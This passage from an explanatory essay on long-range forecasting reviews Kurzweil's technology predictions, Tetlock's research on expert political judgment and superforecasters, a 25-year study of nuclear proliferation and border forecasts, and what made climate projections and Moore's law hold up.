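Kurzweil argues that being a few years late should not matter, because his critics say his predictions will take decades or centuries to come true, if they ever do. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, by passing for human in conversation, by 2029. He says that if one passes in 2033, Kapor will win the money but Kurzweil's vision of the future will have been "essentially correct".

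That defence is fair for predictions of where technology is heading, but Kurzweil also says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. John Rennie points out in his IEEE Spectrum article that a company relying on widespread speech translation by the predicted date could have been in trouble.

Strict and lenient judges also differ over predictions with several parts. Kurzweil wrote that computers with high-resolution displays would range from the size of rings and pins to that of a thin book. He graded this essentially correct, citing book-sized computers and music players not much larger than a credit card. Luu marked a similar prediction wrong because only the book-sized computers existed. If a prediction has four independent parts, each with a 70% chance of coming true, there is a 24% chance that all four will.

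Strict grading can be unfair to a forecaster who wrote unclearly. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that a judge who misreads a prediction will usually mark it wrong, because most random statements about the future are false.

### Late devices and unexpected uses

The military study gives some idea of how often forecasts were late rather than wrong. The Army scientists rated 66 of the 81 forecasts at least half true, and Kott and Perconti judged that 72 had pointed to areas where researchers had made significant progress and were still working. By that count, at least six of the forecasts rated less than half true were still right about the direction of research. Some of those six may never come true, however, because researchers can work on an idea for decades without success.

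Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power were closer than his forecasts of devices. He expected the fastest supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. One critic called this "laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years, since IBM was building such a machine for 2012. Late in 2010, the fastest computer was about an eighth as fast as he had forecast. Both descriptions were accurate, because a large miss in size can be a small miss in time when a quantity grows exponentially. But he expected driverless cars to be in use on highways by 2009, and those took far longer. A trend in computing power can't be used to predict how much computing a car needs to drive itself, or what else it needs.

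Arb's figures suggest that how people will use a technology is harder to predict than the technology itself. Leaving out ambiguous predictions, the three writers were right on 110 of 216 predictions (51%) about what technology could do and 61 of 173 (35%) about how it would affect the economy or culture. If the ambiguous predictions are counted as wrong, the rates are 42% and 31%. Clarke made most of the predictions, but under both methods each writer was right more often about what technology could do than about its effects.

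Dixon made this kind of mistake in 1998. He was roughly right that telephone lines would keep getting cheaper, but he concluded that families would have many of them at home by 2005, and families bought mobile phones instead.

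## How far ahead can political experts see?

Trend lines are little help in predicting whether a government will fall or a country will build a nuclear bomb, so governments and newspapers turn to people who study politics. Most of what researchers know about how well these experts forecast comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting their predictions in the mid-1980s. On most political questions, his experts struggled to beat simple forecasting rules even a few years ahead. On the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists still showed skill 25 years ahead, but the evidence comes from a few dozen people and three countries.

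### Twenty years of predictions

Tetlock published his main results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and asked them about subjects inside and outside their own fields. By 2003 he had more than 82,000 predictions. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience.

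A typical question offered three answers that covered every possibility. For example, an expert might be asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75 to 3.25%, or by more than 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three answers, which gave three probabilities per question. The 82,000 probabilities therefore come from roughly 27,000 answered questions, or about 100 per person.

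The questions covered periods of one to 25 years, but Muehlhauser points out that only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their target dates by 2005. The "long-term" results in the book mostly come from forecasts three to five years ahead.

Tetlock's main finding was that experts were too sure of themselves. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that when they were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. A review, Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting*, reports that about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not.

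Overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of real knowledge. A forecaster who says 90% and is right 70% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81), which is no better than answering 50% every time.

Tetlock's experts barely beat a forecaster who gave all three answers the same probability, though they did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Always predicting that the recent past would continue was more accurate than the experts, and statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect more change in the short term than occurs, which helps explain why the simple rule is hard to beat. Neither years of experience nor working in the relevant field made an expert more accurate.

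### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

Newspapers reduced these findings to a joke that the average expert is about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. Harford (2026) used a version of it in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writing that Tetlock's specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". Tetlock and Gardner explain in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that the chimpanzee originally stood for a baseline, which was how well a system would do if it generated forecasts by chance.

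Tetlock used the chimpanzee metaphor himself but later grew tired of it. In *Superforecasting*, he and Gardner report that the average expert did little better than guessing on many, but not all, of the questions. Experts beat chance most easily when they looked one year ahead, and their accuracy fell close to chance three to five years out. Muehlhauser checked the scores behind that decline and found it smaller than he had assumed from the claim.

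During the Brexit campaign Michael Gove, a British politician who wanted Britain to leave the European Union, cited the book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed him. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading". The book also does not show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because it had almost no data on such forecasts.

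Bryan Caplan, the economist who won all 23 of his public bets, thinks Tetlock was too hard on the experts. On Econlib (2007) he argued that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", meaning random guessing. Tetlock had deliberately left out questions with obvious answers, on which experts would have done well. The fixed answers also ruled out absurd random guesses, such as an economy growing by a million percent. Collins accepts both points but thinks experts should have to beat simple rules, and they did badly on that test. His test is more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a forecast, because the simple rule is free.

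### Foxes and hedgehogs

The more accurate experts differed from the others mainly in how they thought. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing, such as the power of free markets or the coming collapse of the environment, and apply it everywhere. Foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and piece together evidence that may conflict. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

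Foxes also learned more from surprises than hedgehogs did. After an unexpected event, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory requires, and hedgehogs by 19%. Some hedgehogs revised theirs in the wrong direction.

Some hedgehogs defended their failed forecasts by saying that they had nearly been right, or that it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for these defences, but hedgehogs still did worse than foxes. Other hedgehogs said the questions were too short-range, because specific events are hard to predict but the direction of history is clear. This defence could hold for only a few of them at most, since they had opposing views about where history was heading.

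The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. It was also more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

But foxes were more prone to overestimating the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts to break a question into such scenarios. For Canada's possible break-up, for example, they had to give a probability to each of several combinations of election results, referendums and recessions. Probabilities for a complete set of outcomes must add up to 1, but the experts' added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' to 2.09. After the experts had to adjust their figures to add up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Vivid detail makes each scenario seem more likely, especially to people who are good at imagining alternatives.

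### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament among five research teams. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited more than 20,000 volunteers. Over four years IARPA asked nearly 500 questions about world affairs. According to Tetlock and Gardner, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Tetlock called roughly the top 2% of volunteers superforecasters.

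In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report that the project's Brier scores were 25 to 70% lower than its rivals'. The rivals included a prediction market where intelligence analysts with access to classified information traded. A tutorial that took about an hour to read improved volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10% for a year.

These results are strong evidence about forecasting a few months ahead. Muehlhauser reports that most of the forecasts looked one to six months ahead, and Tetlock and Gardner claim measurable skill only up to about a year and a half. The best AI systems have since caught up at this range. Harford reports that they score 68.8 on a benchmark called ForecastBench, compared with 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 50 for always guessing fifty-fifty. But the people and the AI systems answered different questions, and the adjustment for difficulty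 is uncertain.

The questions also left out rare events, because IARPA chose events that its question writers thought had a 10 to 90% chance of happening. Nassim Taleb, known for his writing on rare and extreme events, and his co-authors called the research a "masquerade", arguing that skill on such questions is no evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the skill's value with rough estimates. To warn a government of half the events that will happen, an ordinary forecaster would also raise false alarms on 31% of the events that won't, and a superforecaster on 16%. But they concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect this advantage to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested where it disappears.

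### Forecasts for 2022

Tetlock's early project included a small side exercise with a 25-year horizon, whose last forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues posted the results in 2023, and *Futures & Foresight Science* published them in its March 2024 issue. Very few other long-range forecasts by political experts have included numerical probabilities and been scored.

In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of them were experts who had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question for a slightly different list, including 11 experts who had written about the subject. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible changes to national borders, by secession or by force or negotiation between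 states. Nine of the 34 had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. The non-experts were well-educated generalists, not ordinary members of the public.

Everyone spent only about a minute per country on the nuclear questions and answered on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was only on the first. Counting each appearance, the 25-year base rate was 5 in 42, or 12%. The base rate for borders was 9 in 40, or 23%. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for the two groups and for two simple rules.

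| Subject | Years ahead | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

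The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used frequencies that nobody could know in advance. Even so, at 25 years the proliferation experts had a skill of about 0.5 against it, and the non-experts about 0.2. On borders, both groups scored only about 0.1.

Across all three horizons, the proliferation experts had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts, and the researchers judged this gap very unlikely to be due to chance. On borders, there was no real difference between experts (0.097) and non-experts (0.092). Error also grew faster on borders, by about 0.005 for each extra year, compared with 0.002 for proliferation.

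The proliferation experts gained almost nothing from better calibration, because both groups were well calibrated. They won by separating the dangerous countries from the safe ones. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, give the average 25-year forecast for each country:

| Country | Tested a weapon by the deadline? | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
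| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

Iran was the experts' worst miss. They were more worried about it than the non-experts were, and it did not declare a weapon.

Another way to measure this ability is to pair a country that changed with one that did not, and count how often a forecaster gave the first a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The proliferation experts scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while the non-experts fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, both groups fell from about 86% to 75%.

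### Why bombs were easier than borders

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps when a subject has regular causes that are not obvious to outsiders. Experts have no advantage when the causes are so plain that everyone forecasts well, or when cases differ so much that nobody does. Specialists can list the materials, skills and motives a country needs to build a nuclear bomb. Borders change for too many reasons to list in this way, and hardly anyone is an expert on Sri Lanka, Quebec and the Congo at once.

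In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast puts more weight on technical knowledge. A newspaper reader will probably overestimate how easy a bomb is to build, but can follow a border dispute about as well as a specialist. This fits the false alarm rates. When non-experts put the chance that a country would go nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for experts.

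Etel Solingen, who studies nuclear politics, suspects that many generalists reasoned from a single theory. It holds that states will want their own nuclear weapons because there is no world government and they can't fully trust their protectors. On this theory, rich or threatened countries such as Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia are likely candidates. The table shows that non-experts rated those countries higher than experts did. But non-experts still gave them low probabilities, and the two groups gave Germany almost the same probability, so the theory explains only part of the gap.

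One forecaster's notes from 1997 give an example of the better reasoning. The forecaster judged that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away, and predicted that Israel and the United States would make things hard for would-be nuclear powers in the Middle East. India and Pakistan declared the next year, and North Korea tested a bomb nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues think four questions might reproduce most of such a judgment: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its survival is at stake, whether allies could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or aid could make it stop.

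### How a small yearly risk adds up

Long-range forecasts of rare events need some arithmetic that people often get wrong. If an event has the same chance of happening in every period, and each period is independent of the others, then:

risk over T periods = 1 − (1 − risk in one period)ᵀ

If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The chance of at least one war in the century is therefore 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low.

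Tetlock's forecasters raised their estimates by an average of 4 percentage points when the horizon lengthened from 5 to 10 years, and by 8 more from 10 to 25. But most of those who began with a chance of 10% or more raised it too little. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 19% over ten and 41% over 25. These forecasters probably anchored, staying close to the first number they thought of. The proliferation experts kept closest to the constant-risk formula.

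In 1997 the same people also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares their average answers with what the formula gives when it starts from their ten-year estimate.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Formula, starting from 5% | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
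| Formula, starting from 13% | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The two groups give similar estimates of the risk over a century but different estimates for a decade. The non-experts' answers are inconsistent, because a 13% risk per decade would come to more than 42% over a hundred years unless the danger fell sharply later. Part of the mismatch comes from averaging people with very different views, since compounding their average risk per decade overstates the average risk over a century. But anchoring would also produce this pattern.

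The formula also has a weakness, because it assumes a steady risk. For four of the 40 border questions, the event asked about had happened within five years. At a constant rate, about 16 would have happened within 25 years, but only nine did. Forecasters who raised their estimates too slowly were therefore closer on borders than the formula would have been. Tetlock and colleagues doubt that uneven risk was a problem in this period, but their own counts don't fit a steady risk well. With so few events, the early cluster could also be chance.

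### How much can three countries prove?

All the proliferation events came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical test behind the experts' lead treats 126 comparisons (42 questions at three horizons) as independent. But the same few countries recur across them, and a country that goes nuclear in year one counts as a success at all three horizons, so the real uncertainty is much larger than the test implies. The border events overlap too, since Ethiopia features in three of the nine, and Russia and Serbia in two each.

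About 65% of all answers were zero. The scale jumped from 0 to 10%, and the researchers told people to round down if they thought the true chance was closer to zero. A forecaster who saw a 4% risk and one who saw none therefore gave the same answer. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but it removes the distinctions that matter most for rare disasters. Because so many answers were zero, much of the good score came from answering zero for countries such as Sweden and Brazil.

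Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the experts' advantage came from the countries that were easy to forecast. The advantage remained when they counted only the three countries that went nuclear, and when they added Iran, Iraq and other suspected countries. The first check is weak, because when every country counted went nuclear, anyone who gives higher probabilities scores better. The second is fairer because it includes countries that aroused suspicion but did not test a bomb.

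The researchers also picked slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and left out questions such as who would be president in 25 years. The results can therefore show that skill is possible on some subjects, but not how common it is. The researchers acknowledge this, along with the small samples, the crude measure of expertise and the rushed conditions.

### Skeptics and meliorists

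Tetlock describes a wider debate between radical skeptics and moderate meliorists. Radical skeptics think long-range political forecasting is hopeless and apparent successes are luck. Collins (2016), in *Why prediction is pointless*, notes that some of them blame the nature of the world and others the limits of the human mind. Moderate meliorists think some subjects can be predicted some way ahead, and that selection, training and practice can help forecasters see further.

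The skeptics' best example may be the Arab Spring. In December 2010, police in a Tunisian town confiscated a street vendor's scales, and he set himself on fire. Within a month the country's president had fled, and revolts spread to Egypt, Libya and Syria. Tetlock and Gardner point out that an expert could have called Tunisia liable to revolt in any year for decades. A good forecaster might have estimated the risk of an uprising in the next 25 years, but could not have known the date.

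The meliorists can claim that the study refutes the strongest form of skepticism, which holds that nothing is predictable 25 years ahead. Proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the others. Even on borders, both experts and generalists beat the base rate. The skeptics can reply that expertise added nothing on borders, which made up nearly half of the questions, and that the study covers a calm stretch of history. If someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the proliferation experts would have scored worse on that question than the non-experts, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73, because they had considered it less likely.

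Tetlock and colleagues want each side to state in advance what would change its mind. They illustrate this with effect size, which measures the gap between two groups relative to the spread of the scores. Skeptics might expect expertise to have an effect of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Meliorists might expect 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The observed effect on proliferation was 0.4. If both predictions follow a bell curve, that result is about 800 times as likely under the meliorists' prediction. On borders, where the non-experts were slightly ahead, the result is about six times as likely under the skeptics'. These odds are only illustrative, because the researchers chose the numbers after seeing the results and the odds ignore sampling error. They show that one clear success on a single topic is strong evidence against the claim that long-range skill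 is always zero, but weak evidence of skill on the next topic.

The researchers also fitted curves to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them. The curves suggest that border forecasts would become as bad as always guessing fifty-fifty just after 50 years, while the proliferation experts would still do better than that after 100. These projections deserve little weight because each curve rests on only three horizons, and fifty-fifty guessing is too easy to beat when events are rare.

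The most practical finding is that a group's average forecast beat the base rate and most of its members' forecasts, with the largest benefit at 25 years. At that range, the simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate method designed to combine different people's private information, probably because their forecasts by then differed mostly through random error.

### Warnings that came with conditions

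Political forecasts outside such studies often come with conditions, as climate projections do. Poast's example is the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who warned in 1990 that Europe would return to the instability of its past. In a footnote, Mearsheimer wrote that he was assuming the end of NATO, the Western military alliance. NATO expanded instead, and most of Europe's large powers stayed at peace with one another. Because the condition never held, the forecast was never tested, and Poast goes too far in calling it "actually quite accurate". Researchers can rerun a climate model with the correct emissions, but they can't observe what would have happened in Europe without NATO.

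At a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 "unless we are successful" in preventing it. He also spoke of a future president facing 15, 20 or 25. By 1975 there were seven, counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never declared its weapons. In 2023 there were nine.

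Kennedy's lowest forecast for the number of nuclear powers in 1975 was eight too high, while a forecast of no change would have been three too low. His skill score against the no-change forecast is about −1.7. Three countries had joined the United States in the 18 years after 1945, and extending that trend would have given six nuclear powers in 1975, which is one too low.

Kennedy had stated a condition, however, and governments then did much of what he was calling for. They agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests later that year and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. Those efforts probably explain some of the gap between his forecast and the outcome, and some of it comes from assuming that every country able to build a bomb would want one. We can't tell from the record how much each contributed. Tetlock's forecasters in 1988 and 1997 had an advantage over Kennedy because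 they had already seen decades in which most countries able to build a bomb chose not to.

### The *Global Trends* reports

The US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the American government, began publishing its *Global Trends* reports in 1997. A new one appeared roughly every four years. Most looked 15 to 20 years ahead, and several of their target dates have now passed.

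The reports did well on population, which changes slowly. The edition published in 2000 expected 7.2 billion people in 2015, and there were about 7.4 billion. Their record on political shocks is harder to judge. The 2004 edition included a fictional letter from 2020 describing a new Islamic caliphate, and the group known as Islamic State proclaimed one in 2014. But the caliphate was one of four scenarios. In another, American power continued to shape the world, and in a third, Asian giants led globalization. Judging the edition by the caliphate alone ignores the other scenarios.

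The 2008 edition described a possible pandemic by 2025, caused by a new respiratory disease. It said the disease would probably start in a crowded place where people live close to animals, such as parts of China or Southeast Asia. It named bird flu as the most likely cause and also mentioned coronaviruses. This was a good description of what began in late 2019, except that the cause was a coronavirus rather than bird flu. But the edition gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether its authors put the risk at 5% or 50%. The probability affects what a government should do. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if early signs had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

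Intelligence analysts have often preferred words to numbers, on the grounds that numbers make estimates look more precise than they are. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, describes how, before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30% but told Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He took that to mean the odds were good.

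They then tested whether replacing numbers with words makes forecasts less accurate, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They rounded each probability to the nearest category that intelligence agencies use, such as "likely" or "very unlikely", and accuracy consistently fell. It also fell for forecasts with longer horizons, although a long horizon in that tournament usually meant months. No one has tested whether more precise probabilities also help for forecasts 15 years ahead.

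In a talk summarized in the Long Now Foundation's *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock gave a 70% chance that within ten years American national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities as in 2005. The forecast came due in November 2025, but outsiders can't score it because most of those estimates are secret.

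## What separates the forecasts that held up from those that did not?

Projections of global temperature held up well over several decades. So did cost trends for goods that were already getting cheaper, and specialists' judgments about which countries would build nuclear weapons. Forecasts of border changes, American energy use and most inventions did much worse. Each of the usual explanations for this difference fits some of these cases but not all.

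### Laws that stay the same

Physical laws don't change, so a climate model that worked for 1990 should work for 2020. But the same laws govern the weather, and no one can forecast the weather on a particular day two months ahead.

Weather forecasters measure the current state of the atmosphere and calculate how it will change, but small errors in the measurements grow over time. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that air movements too small to observe would put a forecast off by about a degree within a day or so. The error would then double about every three days, reaching eight degrees after nine more days if nothing slowed its growth. He put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at a few weeks.

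He then distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first kind follows the climate forward in time, for example to predict whether the next century will be colder than this one. The second kind predicts how typical weather would differ if some outside condition changed, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists now also call weather forecasts predictions of the first kind, and *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* uses the term this way for a toy model in which an observer measures the starting state and works forward from there. Predictions of the second kind are like a cook's knowledge that turning up the gas will make a pan of water boil sooner, which doesn't require knowing where the next bubble will form. The old temperature projections were all of the second kind, so errors in the starting weather hardly mattered.

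Politics may have similar slow pressures. Tetlock and colleagues mention research by Daniel Treisman in which the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to forecast over long periods than over short ones. No one can name the year in which a dictatorship will fall, but a slow pressure may make its fall more likely over several decades. Such a pressure is much harder to measure than forcing, though, and no formula can predict the probability of democracy from a rise in income as reliably as warming can be calculated from forcing.

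Stable physical laws don't guarantee accurate forecasts. Ice sheets and the atmosphere obey the same physics, yet projections of sea-level rise by 2300 differ by a factor of 11 for the same emissions. Suckling and Smith tested a set of ten-year climate model runs and found them no significantly more skillful than a simple statistical model. A decade is probably too long for the starting state to help much and too short for the added forcing to stand out from natural fluctuations.

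Forecasters can also do well without a known law. No one can derive from theory how fast solar panels get cheaper, yet people who assumed the past rate would continue did better than detailed models of the energy system.

### Totals and single decisions

Averaging reduces random errors. If 100 independent estimates are each off by about 10%, their average will typically be off by about 1%. This helps explain why the planet's average temperature is easier to project than one region's, and why total energy use is easier to project than coal use.

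Hargreaves and Annan make a similar distinction in *Can we trust climate models?* They find it credible that the world will warm by around 2 to 4°C over this century, depending on emissions, and that land will warm about 50% more than the oceans. But they see little evidence that predictions for small areas, as opposed to broad ones like these, can be trusted.

A border can depend on one decision, such as Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, in which 55% of voters chose to stay in the United Kingdom. Scotland would have voted for independence if a little more than one voter in twenty had switched sides. The vote share reflected more than 3.6 million choices, but the border depended only on whether that share was above 50%. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their border forecasts as if Scotland, Quebec or Kurdistan had broken away. The scores got slightly worse, and experts still did no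 better than non-experts.

Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. If 100 estimates are each 5% too high for the same reason, their average will also be 5% too high. American energy use in 2000 was the sum of choices by about 280 million people, but the best-known forecasts were still far too high because energy prices had risen and machines had become more efficient for nearly everyone at once.

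### Forecasts with conditions attached

Climate projections were graded with a forcing correction, and political forecasts get no similar adjustment. The correction raised the number of old climate projections that matched observations from 10 to 14 out of 17, so the climate record may look good because the grading was lenient.

The skill scores don't support that. Hausfather and colleagues report an average of 0.69 both before and after the correction, with eight of the 17 projections scoring better, eight worse and one the same. The correction helped projections that had assumed the wrong forcing, but it hurt those whose errors had happened to cancel. Part of the rise from ten to 14 may reflect wider margins of error, because scientists don't know the actual forcing exactly.

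The correction also addresses a narrower question than most people ask. Lorenz wrote that people want a forecast of the coming century, but that scientists might have to "settle for" a conditional one.

Some philosophers and political scientists think only conditional claims are worth testing. According to the Mises Institute, Karl Popper approved of predictions of the form "if you want A, do B", which anyone can test by doing B, and rejected prophecies that A will simply happen. Poast argues that a good theory of politics gives different answers in different circumstances, so scoring a plain yes or no is a mistake.

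Iran shows how hard it would be to correct a political forecast. The proliferation experts gave it an average 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and it didn't become one. In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues asked other scholars which outcomes on the nuclear list could plausibly have gone the other way, and Iran's was the only one that qualified. The team then rescored the forecasts as if Iran had gone nuclear between 2008 and 2022.

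If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the experts' Brier score on Iran, calculated from the average 25-year forecasts, would have improved from 0.27 to 0.23, and the non-experts' score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.29. But Iran was one country among many, so the effect size of expertise would have risen only from 0.40 to 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired nuclear weapons, the effect size would have fallen to 0.36. The researchers later wrote that such a chain reaction would make the experts' edge "vanish fast", which is a stronger claim than their calculation supports.

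This exercise changes the outcome, whereas the climate correction changes only the conditions. A similar correction to the political forecasts would require knowing what the experts would have said about Iran if they had known about the later sanctions, the sabotage of its equipment and the 2015 agreement that limited its programme. No one collected those answers in 1988 or 1997, and no one can collect them fairly now.

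A forecaster could write down in advance the conditions a forecast depends on. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having the bomb within ten years. One gives the government a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building a bomb if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of building a bomb if it does. The government survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both forecasters get a poor Brier score of 0.67. If a scorer corrects for the government's survival, the first forecast becomes 90% and scores 0.01, while the second becomes 20% and scores 0.64. The correction distinguishes the first forecaster, who misjudged the government's survival, from the second, who misjudged the weapons programme.

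Even with such records, the correction would be less reliable than it is in climate science. Emissions affect the temperature, but the temperature has so far had little effect on emissions, so a modeller can rerun the model with the actual emissions. But governments impose sanctions on countries they think are close to building a bomb. Sanctions therefore depend partly on the event the forecaster is trying to predict, and a comparison of countries with and without them could make it look as if sanctions made a bomb more likely.

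Correcting a forecast's assumed conditions doesn't always make it accurate, either. The 1979 forecast of American energy use was far too high even with nearly the right prices.

### Things that hardly change

Some long-range forecasts are accurate because little changes over the period they cover. Lorenz observed that anyone can make an excellent forecast for a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age will not have begun. Similarly, forecasting the world's population 15 years from now is much easier because most of the people who will be counted are already alive.

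Tetlock and colleagues included a topic only if between 5 and 25% of its cases changed over 25 years. With a lower rate, anyone who always answered "no change" would get a nearly perfect score. Even within those limits, always answering "no change" did much better on nuclear weapons than answering 50% every time.

Slow change therefore explains low error better than it explains skill. Borders and nuclear status both changed slowly, but experts showed much more skill on nuclear status. To beat the simple rule, a forecaster has to identify the few cases that will change.

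Long stability can also end without much warning. Lorenz described "almost intransitive" systems, which stay in one condition for a long time and then move to another without any outside change. He noted a conjecture that ice ages come and go in this way. A forecast of "no change" for such a system is nearly always right, but it fails when the system shifts, which is when people most need an accurate forecast.

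American energy use and global temperatures both departed from long-running patterns in the 1970s. Climate scientists had a physical reason to expect the change in temperatures, but energy forecasters had no comparable theory of when people would start to save energy.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Engineers, investors and governments respond to forecasts, which can make a forecast come true or keep it from coming true. What scientists publish about the atmosphere can affect it only by changing what people do.

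Moore's law is the best-known example. In 1965 Gordon Moore used seven years of data to predict that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year until 1975, when it would reach about 65,000. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) reports that Moore expected manufacturers to use existing methods and make very large chips. His number was about right, but manufacturers reached it largely by making the components smaller. In 1975 Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

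By then Moore's forecast was becoming a target. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, and engineers had to deliver regular breakthroughs to keep up with it. Moore said that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). Mollick (2006) argues that foreign competition helped establish the law as a fact in the industry.

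A target can have this effect because each new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and testing equipment at the same time. Suppliers have to start work years earlier and need to know what the others are aiming for. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes a 1992 workshop where about 200 people from American companies, universities and government planned five generations of chips up to 2007. They also set cost shares, including 35% of the cost of processing a silicon wafer for printing circuit patterns. Many organizations then used the roadmap to plan development and choose investments.

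The 1994 update assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the participants couldn't agree on how much slower progress would be, so they kept the old rate. A forecast kept for this reason reflects a shared plan as much as a belief about the future.

Moore's forecast was self-fulfilling only in a limited sense. *Philosophy and Ideology* (Jordan, 1963) strictly defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first and leads people to act in ways that make it true. Moore was extending an existing trend, so his forecast may have sustained progress but didn't start it.

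Memory chip capacity also grew faster than the industry's supposed target of doubling every two years. Flamm reports that a new generation of chips typically arrived every three years and held four times as much as the last. At that pace, capacity grows about 100-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold at the target rate.

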